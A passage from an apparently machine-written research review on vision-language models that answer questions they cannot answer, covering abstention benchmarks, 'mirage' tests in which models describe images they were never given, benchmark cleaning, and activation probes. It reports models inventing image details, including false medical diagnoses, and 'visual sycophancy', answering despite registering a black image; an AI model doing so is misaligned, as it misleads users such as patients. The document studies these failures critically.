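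The figure for subjective questions is doubtful because it doesn't fit the full results. Subjective questions made up 31.2% of Llama-3.2-90B's refusals, so it declined about half of the subjective questions. With five models in the table, this one alone should have brought their average to at least 10%. Declining may not be the best reply to these questions anyway, and they make up about a third of the benchmark. A model that says a photograph evokes a sense of connection is offering an opinion, which is different from inventing a fact about the scene.

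On the full benchmark, 28 models declined an average of 21.3% of questions, ranging from 7.4% for QVQ-72B to 55.3% for Llama-3.2-90B. Larger models declined only slightly more often. Zhu and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of five strong models tried to answer it, so the average is lower than it would be without this filter. The filter could also distort the comparison between question types, since it removed the questions of each type that most of those five models declined.

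*VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) tests models with questions about things that don't exist. It uses 300 pictures of surreal objects, creatures that are part animal and part machine, and fictional figures, with five questions for each, such as what a mechanical horse consumes to keep running. Every prompt let the model return the number 5 if the answer was uncertain. GPT-4.1 abstained on 14% to 34% of the questions, depending on the type of picture, when it was given four wrong answers to choose from, and on 50% to 81% when it was given no options.

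The increase may not be due to removing the options, because the prompt without options still included an instruction to write an option number, and 5 was the only number given. Under that prompt, LLaVA-7B abstained on at least 95% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 97.2% of 1,000 answerable questions about everyday photographs, so it may have just been following the format. VisionTrap is therefore better evidence of how strongly a prompt can change abstention than of how models treat imaginary subjects.

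### When evidence disappears by degrees

Most of these tests compare a clear picture with one that lacks the answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, also tested what happens in between. They generated 240 indoor scenes and placed furniture between the camera and a target object. They measured how much of the target remained visible as

$$r = \frac{\text{visible pixels of the target with the blocker present}}{\text{visible pixels of the target with the blocker removed}}$$

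If r was below 0.05, they counted the target as fully hidden. Questions about its position, distance or size were then unanswerable, but "Is it visible?" had the answer "no". For partly hidden targets, they kept a question only if human reviewers could answer it from the visible part.

A careful viewer would decline to answer more often as the target disappeared, but the eight models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, showed this tendency only weakly and inconsistently. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported average accuracy of around 30% under occlusion.

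The same version reported accuracy below 10% when perspective was misleading. In these scenes, two objects of the same kind are in full view, but the camera is closer to one of them. The nearer object looks larger even if it is the same size or smaller. The first version treated declining to answer as the only correct response to a question about the objects' real sizes.

The revised version no longer does this, because a single picture can contain enough geometric cues to recover the true sizes. It counts the physically right answer as correct and reports abstention separately. The figure of below 10% is weak evidence that models answer unanswerable questions, since some of those questions may have been answerable. The revised results still show a perceptual failure, because models chose the object that merely looked larger more often when the picture conflicted more strongly with the real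 sizes.

Zhang and colleagues also asked models to choose the most useful of five views. The stronger models often picked the right one, but they did much worse when they first had to notice that the current view was inadequate. VAD-R shows a similar difference between recognising that evidence is missing when asked and acting on that without being asked.

Degrading a picture can make models less likely to decline a question. Zhu and colleagues added two kinds of random noise to 250 images and repeated the questions with five models. Every model declined less often with both kinds, by between 1.4 and 8.4 percentage points. Reducing the contrast had mixed effects. The researchers suggest that a noisy picture still contains enough recognisable patterns to give a false impression of understanding. This would be a serious weakness for blind users, whose photographs are often blurred or badly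 lit, although the experiment used artificial noise on existing images.

### How current are the figures?

None of these five studies tests the strongest models of late 2026. VisionTrap and MoHoBench mainly cover models from 2024 and the first half of 2025. The newest models in the simulated-video study are GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the newest in the spatial study is GPT-5.4. VAD-R has the most recent models of the five, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, but its three closed models are all smaller, cheaper versions.

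Comparisons within model families give little sign that newer models decline more often unless prompted to. On VAD-R, abstention recall under direct answering was 18.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 22.0% for the newer and larger Qwen3.8-27B, a difference well within the margin of error for 150 questions. Under explicit judgement, accuracy over both kinds of question rose from 83.4% to 89.7%. On the simulated videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 35% of unanswerable questions under the standard prompt and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 30%. When the prompt allowed them to say "I don't know", the newer model did better, at 83% compared with 71%.

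## Do models describe images they were never given?

In the tests described so far, the model received a picture or video that lacked the answer. In a missing-image test, it receives only the text, such as "What colour is the woman's umbrella?" with no photograph attached. Every question about the picture is then unanswerable, including label and state questions that could be answered from almost any photograph. The correct reply is that there is no image, and this is hard to dispute because there are no background details for an annotator to miss.

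Models often describe images they were never given. Researchers call it a mirage when a model describes an image, or answers a question about it, as if it had seen it, though the image is absent or isn't the one asked about. This can happen in ordinary use when an upload fails or a program passes on a question without its attachment.

### Two hundred questions without pictures

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, tested versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude on Phantom-0, its set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates and floor plans. The models received each question as written, with no image and no other instructions. The researchers added "Answer based on the image" only where a question could be read as a general one, such as what phase the moon is in. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the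 missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

Averaged over the categories, the models confidently described visual details of images they were never given more than 60% of the time. For most models, the rate rose to 90–100% when the prompt included a common evaluation instruction, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Developers use such instructions to keep answers tied to the image, but the wording also implies that an image was provided. The consumer apps reported missing images more often than the same models did through the API. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question removed most of that advantage.

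The mirage rate may be somewhat too high, because the judge didn't have to check that a reply described a picture. A textbook answer, or a refusal that gave some other reason, would also count as a mirage. But many of the replies that Asadi and colleagues print clearly do describe a picture. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, each citing the features a student would learn to look for. A reader who compared the two replies would realise that something was wrong, but neither reply gives any sign of it on its own.

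The researchers falsely told Gemini 3 Pro that a medical image was attached and asked for a description and final diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single outcomes, but diseases together outnumbered them. These included melanoma, other cancers and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment. The results come from only one model and one prompt. People who send a photograph of a mole usually have some reason to worry, so the model may have been reproducing the kind of case that people write about. GPT-5 made the opposite error on one Phantom-0 question, reporting that a nonexistent chest X-ray was clear, which could be just as dangerous for a patient.

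### Training helped, then the rate rose again

OpenAI published a similar test seven months earlier. The company deleted all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. According to *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training GPT-5 on tasks that lacked something essential, such as the image a question was about, and rewarding it for honestly admitting that it couldn't do them.

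The improvement didn't carry over to later models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from December, gives the share of replies that answered despite the missing chart, with the prompts split by how strictly they fixed the form of the answer:

| Model | Strict output rules | Lenient output rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes part of the rise to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which don't allow the model to mention that a chart is missing. GPT-5.2 followed the format instead of abstaining. The format can't explain the whole rise, because the rate also rose by 20 points under lenient rules, and GPT-5.1 had done equally well under strict and lenient rules.

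Later cards don't continue the series. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates deceptive behaviour from conversations representative of real use, and the contents of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) list no missing-image test. Missing images are presumably rare in real conversations, so this kind of estimate could stay low even if a model invented a picture nearly every time one was missing.

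Outside researchers have tested newer models. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, gave 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, questions from ten collections under four equally common conditions: the right image, an unrelated image of the same kind, an unrelated image of another kind, and a black image. They report mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0% of all questions, but a quarter of the questions came with the right image, so the highest possible rate is 75%. The models answered between 76% and 100% of the questions that came with a wrong or black image. These results can't be compared directly with those of *Mirage*, because most of the wrong or black images here were real pictures, but neither study suggests that the problem went away with newer models. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) links mirages to training data that lacks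 examples with absent or mismatched images. It reports that further training reduces mirages but also makes models decline some questions they should answer.

### How much of a benchmark score needs the image?

A mirage can also be correct. If a question and its answer options contain enough clues, a model can describe an imaginary X-ray and still choose the right option. Asadi and colleagues therefore ran four models on six established benchmarks with and without the images, and defined

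$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

Running a benchmark without its images, known as a no-image control, is a sound way to find questions that don't need the picture. The ratio is harder to interpret, because some answers are right by luck. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and the text contains no clues at all. A model without the images will still get about 25 right. If it gets 50 right with them, its mirage score is 50%, although nothing in the text helped it. If c is the accuracy expected from random guessing, a fairer ratio is

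$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images} - c}{\text{accuracy with images} - c} \times 100\%$$

This gives 0% for the model above. For a model that gets 55 right without the images and 75 with them, the mirage score is 73% and the corrected score is 30 out of 50, or 60%.

Luck matters even more in yes/no tests. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) ran the yes/no object test POPE on seven open models. Qwen3-VL-32B was right 96% of the time with the images and 50% without them. Its mirage score would be 52%, even though its accuracy without the images was no better than a coin toss.

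*Mirage* reports enough detail to apply the correction for three of its models and three of its benchmarks. The table uses a chance rate of 20% for MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medicine), which have five answer options, and 25% for MMMU-Pro (university subjects), which has four.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
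| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
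| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

The average falls from 63% to 47%. That is still high for tests of vision, and every model scored above chance without the images, so the main finding holds in a weaker form.

A second claim in *Mirage* is less well supported. Asadi and colleagues report that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the extra accuracy that the images added. On a yes/no test this result is nearly guaranteed, since guessing gives about 50% and the images can add at most another 50 points. The claim also conflicts with the table, where Gemini 3 Pro gained more from the images than it scored without them on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. Those figures come from the researchers' work on cleaning the benchmarks, so they may reflect a separate run.

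### A text-only model that beat radiologists

The researchers tested how well a model could answer using only clues in the text. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't process images, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out part of the same test, it outperformed every frontier VLM in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

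The small model can't read X-rays, so the result reflects how the test is written. The model had learned from 100,000 examples which answers tend to go with which wording, while the radiologists had no such practice. He and Chen found the same kind of shortcut in sets of unanswerable questions, using a question-only probe. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore not enough to show that a model has examined the X-ray.

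Benchmark makers often look for such questions by telling a model that there is no image and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks. On all three, the model was less accurate than when they left the image out without saying so. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, the model did better in 23 when the missing image wasn't mentioned, worse in five and equally well in two.

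They conclude that a model that answers as if it had an image draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. They acknowledge that this is an inference, since they didn't examine the model's internal workings. The guessing prompt also required a written reason, which could have changed the answers in other ways, and the comparison used only one model. Whatever the explanation, a benchmark maker who relies on the guessing prompt will leave in some questions that models can answer without the picture.

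### Repairing a benchmark with B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a repair called B-Clean for comparing a chosen group of models:

1. Run every model on the benchmark without the images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model got right.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the ones already removed, and also remove whatever it gets right.
4. Test the models with images on the remaining questions.

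They applied it to the three benchmarks above, without the optional third step. It removed about three-quarters of the questions from each.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

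B-Clean also discards questions that models answer correctly by luck. Three models guessing independently on a four-option question have a 58% chance that at least one is right (1 − 0.75³), so B-Clean would discard more than half of a benchmark even if every question required its image. With ten models, it would discard 94%. A discarded question is therefore not necessarily a bad one. The researchers partly allow for this, noting that heavy filtering need not mean poor quality.

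GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on two of the benchmarks, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that answers found without vision had inflated the original rankings. But the new gaps are only one or two points, and with about 400 to 500 questions per set, each score has a margin of error of more than four points. The change is clearer on MMMU-Pro, where GPT-5.1's original eight-point lead disappeared.

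B-Clean also provides some of the best evidence that models use images. All three models had answered every remaining question wrongly without the picture, so a model that ignored the picture and repeated its earlier answer would score zero. With the images, they scored between 67% and 73% on MMMU-Pro. On MicroVQA they scored close to the 20% expected from guessing, so there is little sign that they got anything useful from the images, though the remaining questions may be very hard.

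### Does a model ignore the picture when it has one?

A model that can answer without an image may still use one when it is given. Someone who hasn't seen a banana can say it is probably yellow, but will say "green" when shown an unripe one. Asadi and colleagues accept this and don't claim that models never use images.

A single reply also can't show whether a model used the image it was given. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore infers mirages with the image present by comparing the model's replies with and without the image. But identical replies are ambiguous, because a model asked the color of a ripe banana can correctly answer "yellow" whether or not it uses the image. Better tests change what the image shows, remove varying amounts of it, or use questions whose answers are hard to guess.

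Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, took the last approach. They collected 540 images with their original questions from 21 public benchmarks, then kept the images the same and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four harder questions about each. It wrote three of these with text to build on, such as the original question, and the fourth from the image alone.

Six open models then answered all the questions with and without the images. On the original questions, they were right 40% to 69% of the time with the images and 5% to 9% without them, which gives mirage scores of 10% to 15%. On the new questions, accuracy without images was between 1.5% and 9.4%. High mirage scores are therefore not inevitable. It isn't clear whether the questions or the models explain the contrast with *Mirage*, because Singla and colleagues had no budget to run the no-image control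 on closed models. Without images, the models may have declined to answer or confidently invented wrong answers, so low accuracy doesn't show that they noticed the image was missing.

All eleven models in the study did worst on the questions written from the image alone, mainly because those questions are harder. Between the original questions and these, the six open models lost 25 to 40 points with the images but only 2 to 5 points without them, so clues in the text can't account for most of the drop. People also had to correct 42.8% of the answers that Gemini had written for the new questions. Singla and colleagues instead read the low scores as a first sign that models lean on the wording of easier questions.

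Lan and colleagues tested seven models on the same POPE questions while varying how much of each image was visible. The models scored 94% to 98% with intact images, 76% to 81% with three-quarters of the image area blacked out, and 50% to 57%, about chance, with no image. The models clearly used the images, but much of the test can be answered from a rough impression of the scene.

The researchers then altered the object that each question asked about, using only pictures where the correct answer had been "yes":

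| Picture | Share of "yes" answers on POPE |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% to 99% |
| Object blacked out along its outline | 67% to 94% |
| Whole rectangle around the object blacked out | 44% to 84% |
| Object replaced with something unrelated | 27% to 63% |

The second row is weak evidence against the models, since a black shape can have the outline of a dog and a viewer might reasonably say there is a dog. The last row is stronger evidence because the object is gone, nothing hides the place where it was, and the answer should always be "no".

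To see what was pushing the models towards "yes", Lan and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers:

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

A positive Δ favours "yes". With no image, Δ was close to zero. With the object replaced, it stayed well above that level. The models were using the rest of the scene to guess at the object. A baseball field, for example, makes a glove likely even when there isn't one in view.

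Offering a third answer, "unknown", made little difference in most cases. With no image, InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time and the other six models never did. But when given images that were mostly random noise, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-32B chose it about 80% of the time.

The type of damage also matters in medical images. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) degraded images step by step for MedGemma, a medical VLM. Using only questions that the model had answered correctly with the clean image, it counted how often the model still gave an answer at the level of damage where its performance broke down. On retinal photographs, MedGemma answered 64.8% of the questions when the damage was noise but only 16.0% when it was blur. On photographs of skin lesions, it answered every question with either type of damage.

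## Why do models answer when they can recognise that evidence is missing?

Most models declined far more unanswerable questions about Pramono and colleagues' simulated videos once the prompt allowed "I don't know", so they could detect many gaps in the evidence that they otherwise didn't mention. Researchers have proposed three explanations. First, the usual training loss does little to make a model depend on the image, and it is never applied to inputs that lack a suitable image. Second, a model may register that evidence is missing without this affecting its reply. Third, training and grading may reward answers over abstentions. All three could be true, but the evidence for some is stronger than for others.

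### The cost of ignoring the image

In training, a model receives a question Q, an image V and a target answer A. Its loss is the average of −log p(A | Q, V), where p is the probability the model assigns to the target. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs for a given question and image. This minimum is the conditional entropy H(A | Q, V), which measures how unpredictable the answer is given the question and image.

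*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* compares two ideal models on this basis. One reads the image, and its lowest possible loss is H(A | Q, V). The other ignores the image and learns only which answers tend to follow which questions, so its lowest loss is H(A | Q). The gap between them is

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, meaning how much the image tells us about the answer when we already have the question.

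Suppose a training set asks "What colour is the banana?" 100 times. The answer is "yellow" 99 times and "green" once, and the picture always shows which. A model that reads the picture can reach a loss of zero. A model that ignores it does best by giving "yellow" a probability of 0.99. That costs 0.0145 bits on each yellow banana and 6.64 bits on the green one, for an average of

$$0.99 \times 0.0145 + 0.01 \times 6.64 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}$$

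If all the questions were about umbrellas, and half the umbrellas were red and half black, ignoring the picture would increase the model's loss by one bit per question. In a training set with nine banana questions for every umbrella question, the average increase would be only 0.17 bits.

Real questions vary about as much in how far the image helps. The paper tested five models on questions from ten subject areas. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly without the image. The image raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points in one area and by 77.3 in another. These figures include lucky guesses, so they don't measure the mutual information directly.

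The equation shows why a model's reliance on the image can stay weak. But whenever the image adds information, a model that uses it still achieves a lower loss, and trained models clearly do use images. A small penalty for ignoring images can't by itself explain why a model that reads them well also answers when the evidence is missing.

### Inputs that training never covers

A better explanation is that the loss is an average over the training set only. If every training question comes with the picture it is about, how the model responds to a black image or the wrong picture doesn't affect the loss.

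The paper supposes that the model fills this gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\, \hat{p}(v \mid q)\, dv \approx p(a \mid q, v^{*})$$

Here ∅ stands for the missing image, p̂(v | q) is how likely image v is for question q, based on the training data, and v* is the most likely image. Without a photograph, such a model would answer a question about the woman's umbrella as if it had been shown a typical umbrella photograph. People also tend to collect pictures that show something noteworthy, which would fit Gemini 3 Pro's tendency to diagnose diseases in medical images it never received.

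This averaging is an assumption, and the last step of the equation works only if one kind of image is much more likely than the rest. The claim about missing training examples is easier to test. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples and measured how often it gave a mirage in reply to three kinds of unsuitable image:

| Fine-tuning examples | Black image | Wrong image, same subject area | Wrong image, other subject area |
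|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% |
| Right images only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| Right images, plus black images with a reply that declines | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% |

Fine-tuning on right images alone raised the overall mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding black images to the training data eliminated mirages on black images but barely changed the rate on wrong ones. We would expect this if a model learns to decline only for the kinds of input that training covers. Human checks found that the automatic judge tends to overstate mirage rates, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large.

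The form of the answers may also have contributed. The target answers had a median length of three tokens, which is too short to mention a problem with the image. Simply instructing the original model to answer directly raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%.

Improving the match between questions and images did not help on its own. The researchers trained the module that connects the visual encoder to the language model so that each question matched its own image more closely than others. Without further training or filtering, the mirage rate rose from 45.0% to 72.6%. The missing examples therefore seem to matter more than the small penalty for ignoring the picture.

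The lidded cup at the bus stop differs because the photograph is real and the question is about it. Training may well include such pairs of photographs and questions, with answers from people who guessed or who knew more than the photograph showed. If 70% of those answers are "coffee", a model minimises its loss by giving "coffee" a probability of 70%, even if it recognises the lid perfectly.

### Reading answerability from activations

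If a model registers that evidence is missing, some trace of this should appear in its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a reply. He and Chen looked for one in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. For 1,226 questions from their benchmark VAD-R, they recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply would begin. They averaged these separately for the answerable questions (μ_A) and the unanswerable ones (μ_U). The line from one average to the other gives an axis, and any new question with activations h gets a score for its position along it:

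$$z = \frac{(h - c) \cdot \hat{d}}{\sigma}, \qquad \hat{d} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_U}{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_U \rVert}$$

The point c is midway between the two averages, and σ is the spread of the scores. A positive score puts the question on the answerable side.

He and Chen built the axis from explicit-judgement prompts, then used it to score activations from direct answering. On 326 further questions, these scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 90.0%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so guessing would give 50%. Activations from explicit judgement reached 92.0% on the same axis. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 94.0% for direct answering and 94.5% for explicit judgement, yet that model declined fewer than one in five unanswerable questions when answering directly.

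The separation is probably clearer on VAD-R than it would be elsewhere, because its unanswerable questions include only those that a Qwen model scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for lacking evidence. This filter presumably removed many borderline questions.

A probe can also detect features of a dataset instead of answerability. Within VAD-R, probes given only the question or only the image did no better than chance, which is evidence against reliance on simple cues. However, each of those probes was trained on about 240 questions, far fewer than the 1,226 used for the axis.

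A more serious problem is that classifiers trained on one benchmark can do poorly on others. He and Chen trained two more elaborate classifiers on VAD-R, one of them as part of their training method Rep2Act. The classifiers' AUROC was 91% and 93% on VAD-R, but about 57% on TUBench and 56% and 58% on UNK-VQA. Doubtful labels may explain some of the drop on UNK-VQA. The classifiers may also have learned to detect little besides details that are too small or blocked from view, which account for most of the missing evidence in VAD-R.

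A probe trained on videos in which a wall hides the outcome might only detect walls, so Pramono and colleagues also tested it on videos that stop too soon or come with a faulty question. In Qwen3-VL-8B, AUROC across twelve such pairings of training and test sets ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 and averaged 0.79. The highest figure came from a probe trained on hidden outcomes and tested on questions with impossible premises. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test labels to pick the best layer for each pairing.

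The probes did about as well when the researchers kept only the unanswerable videos for which the model had invented an answer. So the signal is often present even when the reply shows no sign of it. Two other open models gave broadly similar results, although one pairing in LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B was close to chance.

### Turning the signal up and down

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Pramono and colleagues tested whether the signal affects replies by changing it directly, a technique called activation steering. They took the average difference between activations for unanswerable and answerable videos at one layer. While the model was writing, they added a multiple of this difference for answerable videos and subtracted it for unanswerable ones. In the results below, they computed the difference from one kind of scene and applied it to another.

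| Model | Prompt | Answerable videos declined, signal added | Unanswerable videos declined, signal subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Standard | 0% → 1% | 10% → 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | With permission | 11% → 54% | 67% → 32% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Standard | 3% → 17% | 47% → 40% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | With permission | 25% → 39% | 78% → 70% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | Standard | 13% → 50% | 41% → 35% |
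| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | With permission | 16% → 50% | 52% → 34% |

When the prompt allowed "I don't know", adding the signal made Qwen3-VL-8B decline more than half of the questions it could have answered. Under the standard prompt, adding it had almost no effect. The researchers compare the prompt to a gate that lets an existing signal reach the reply. This comparison fits Qwen3-VL-8B well and Gemma partly, but it does not fit LLaVA, where the signal had much the same effect under both prompts.

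The steering results also leave open whether a direction that makes a model say "I don't know" encodes a recognition that evidence is missing or a tendency to decline. No single direction works in every case. Directions from scenes with hidden outcomes, and from faulty questions about those scenes, raised abstention on other kinds of answerable video to 75%. Directions from the chaotic scenes raised it only to 15%, although the one from videos that stop too soon reached 70% on its own kind of scene. A wall makes it obvious that something is missing, which may be why directions from the hidden-outcome scenes transfer better.

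He and Chen found a weaker link between a model's internal scores and its behaviour on photographs. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B so that its scores under direct answering moved towards those under explicit judgement. The model then correctly answered or declined 77.3% of questions, compared with 76.7% after the same training without this step, so changing a model's internal scores is evidently not enough to change its behaviour.

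### Black images and "visual sycophancy"

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, separate several ways in which a model can fail to decline. They gave nine open models 1,000 questions each, first with the real photograph and then with a black image, and made three checks in order:

1. Does the black image make statements such as "The image is completely black" clearly more probable?
2. Does it also change the model's word probabilities as it writes a reply?
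3. Does the model then give an answer, or does it say that there is nothing to see?

| Name | Statements about a black image more probable? | Word probabilities change? | Reply | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | No | – | – | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | Yes | No | – | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Gives an answer | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | Yes | Yes | Declines | 47.8% |

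Sycophancy usually means telling users what they want to hear. Nobody pressed the models for an answer here. Hong and Quan use the term only for a model that registers the black image and still gives the kind of answer a user would expect, a pattern they also call "split beliefs". Two people who read 25 of these replies agreed that 20 answered directly without any sign that the image was black.

Earlier versions of the paper reported visual sycophancy at 75.9%. They counted a model's reply as an invented answer if it was more probable than a stock refusal. A model's own reply is nearly always more probable, even when it is itself a refusal, so this method miscounted 4,299 refusals as invented answers. The corrected share ranges from 14.7% to 35.8%, depending on which of the thresholds Hong and Quan tried is used for the second check.

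In all nine models, a probe of the activations could distinguish black images from real ones at least 99% of the time. Yet the share of black images for which a model invented an answer ranged from 1.1% for Qwen3-VL-32B to 99.4% for Molmo2-4B, so a strong internal signal can be a poor guide to behaviour. "Perceptual blindness" is also a doubtful name for the cases given that label, because 86% of them come from Molmo2-4B, whose activations separate the two kinds of image almost perfectly.

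A model that has learned to decline questions about black images also won't necessarily decline other unanswerable questions. Qwen3-VL-8B invented an answer for 4.7% of black images, but on the simulated videos it declined only 28% of unanswerable questions under the standard prompt.

### Evidence that models encode but do not use

Models also fail to use evidence that is in the picture. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied answerable questions about an object's colour, material or shape, using about 6,000 photographs. When a model calls a red traffic light green, either it never encoded the red or it encoded it but didn't use it.

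To test whether a model that answered wrongly had encoded the visual evidence, researchers converted its activations for the image patches showing the object into a ranking of its vocabulary. If "red" consistently ranks above "green", "blue" and the other colours, the activations contain evidence for red. A second probe checked whether the model had located the object. By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

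A probe can be wrong, so the researchers also calculated a lower bound. They added visual noise to the object and counted how often the probe then found no evidence:

$$\text{share of errors with unused evidence} \ge 1 - \frac{P(\text{probe finds no evidence})}{P(\text{probe finds no evidence after noise})}$$

Suppose the probe finds no evidence in 15 of 100 errors, and none in 60 of the same 100 after the noise is added. If it would find none at least 60% of the time when evidence is absent, then at most 15/60 = 25% of the errors lack evidence. The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

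As a further check, the researchers increased attention from text tokens to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the probe's classification of the errors, but about three-quarters of those with supposedly usable evidence remained.

This study didn't test abstention, but it suggests that the gap between models' activations and their replies is a general weakness, not limited to saying "I can't tell". The gap doesn't explain all the errors. In about 16% of LLaVA's errors and 30% of Qwen's, the model probably never encoded the information it needed. A model may also encode a dish's appearance clearly but lack the information to name it. Training models to act on a signal of missing evidence would not fix either problem.

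### Can a model tell what it expects from what it sees?

A model might detect that the cup has a lid and still write "coffee" because the idea of coffee, once active, is hard to distinguish from coffee in the picture. *Mirage Probes* proposes a similar explanation for one kind of mirage, in which the model builds a "spurious image", a false internal picture that it then describes. It attributes other mirages to textual bias, where the wording alone leads to an answer.

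The researchers rephrased each question four times and kept cases where, with the same real image, one wording led to a mirage-like reply and another did not. In two open models, linear probes distinguished the two kinds of reply correctly 57% to 75% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. A classifier given only the text of the replies was right 45% to 67% of the time. The probes did best on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans. In that set, 98% of the mirage-like cases involved questions that a judging model rated as impossible to answer without the image, compared with 58% and 50% in the other two sets.

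This fits the idea of a spurious image but doesn't demonstrate one. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational. Their labels are rough, since a model can use the image to answer correctly and still give the same reply it gave without the image.

In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested the confusion more directly by injecting concepts into six VLMs. They measured how a model's activations change when it discusses a concept such as dogs, then added that pattern while the model processed a plain grey image. They then asked the model what it saw, whether anyone had injected a thought, and what the thought was.

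Only Gemma-3-27B could reliably name the injected idea beyond what the injection would produce anyway. In 34.7% of trials, it did so without claiming to see the object, and it reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one. When the image showed an unrelated object, its success rate fell to 2.7%. Stronger injections made it more likely to say that it saw the object. Removing one sentence from the prompt, explaining that injected thoughts are separate from the image, raised the share of trials in which Gemma reported the injected object as visible from 23% to 65%.

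The confusion also affects ordinary descriptions. The researchers added visual patterns for absent objects to the part of the model that processes the image, then asked for captions of 108 real photographs. Up to 87% of the captions mentioned the absent object. The effect showed up much less in yes/no questions, where "yes" answers rose from 7% to at most 19%.

A strong expectation could plausibly work like an injected idea. A model would then have no reason to decline to answer, because the coffee would seem to be in the picture. But the researchers induced these activations artificially, and they leave open whether ordinary hallucinations arise this way.

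### Do training and grading reward guessing?

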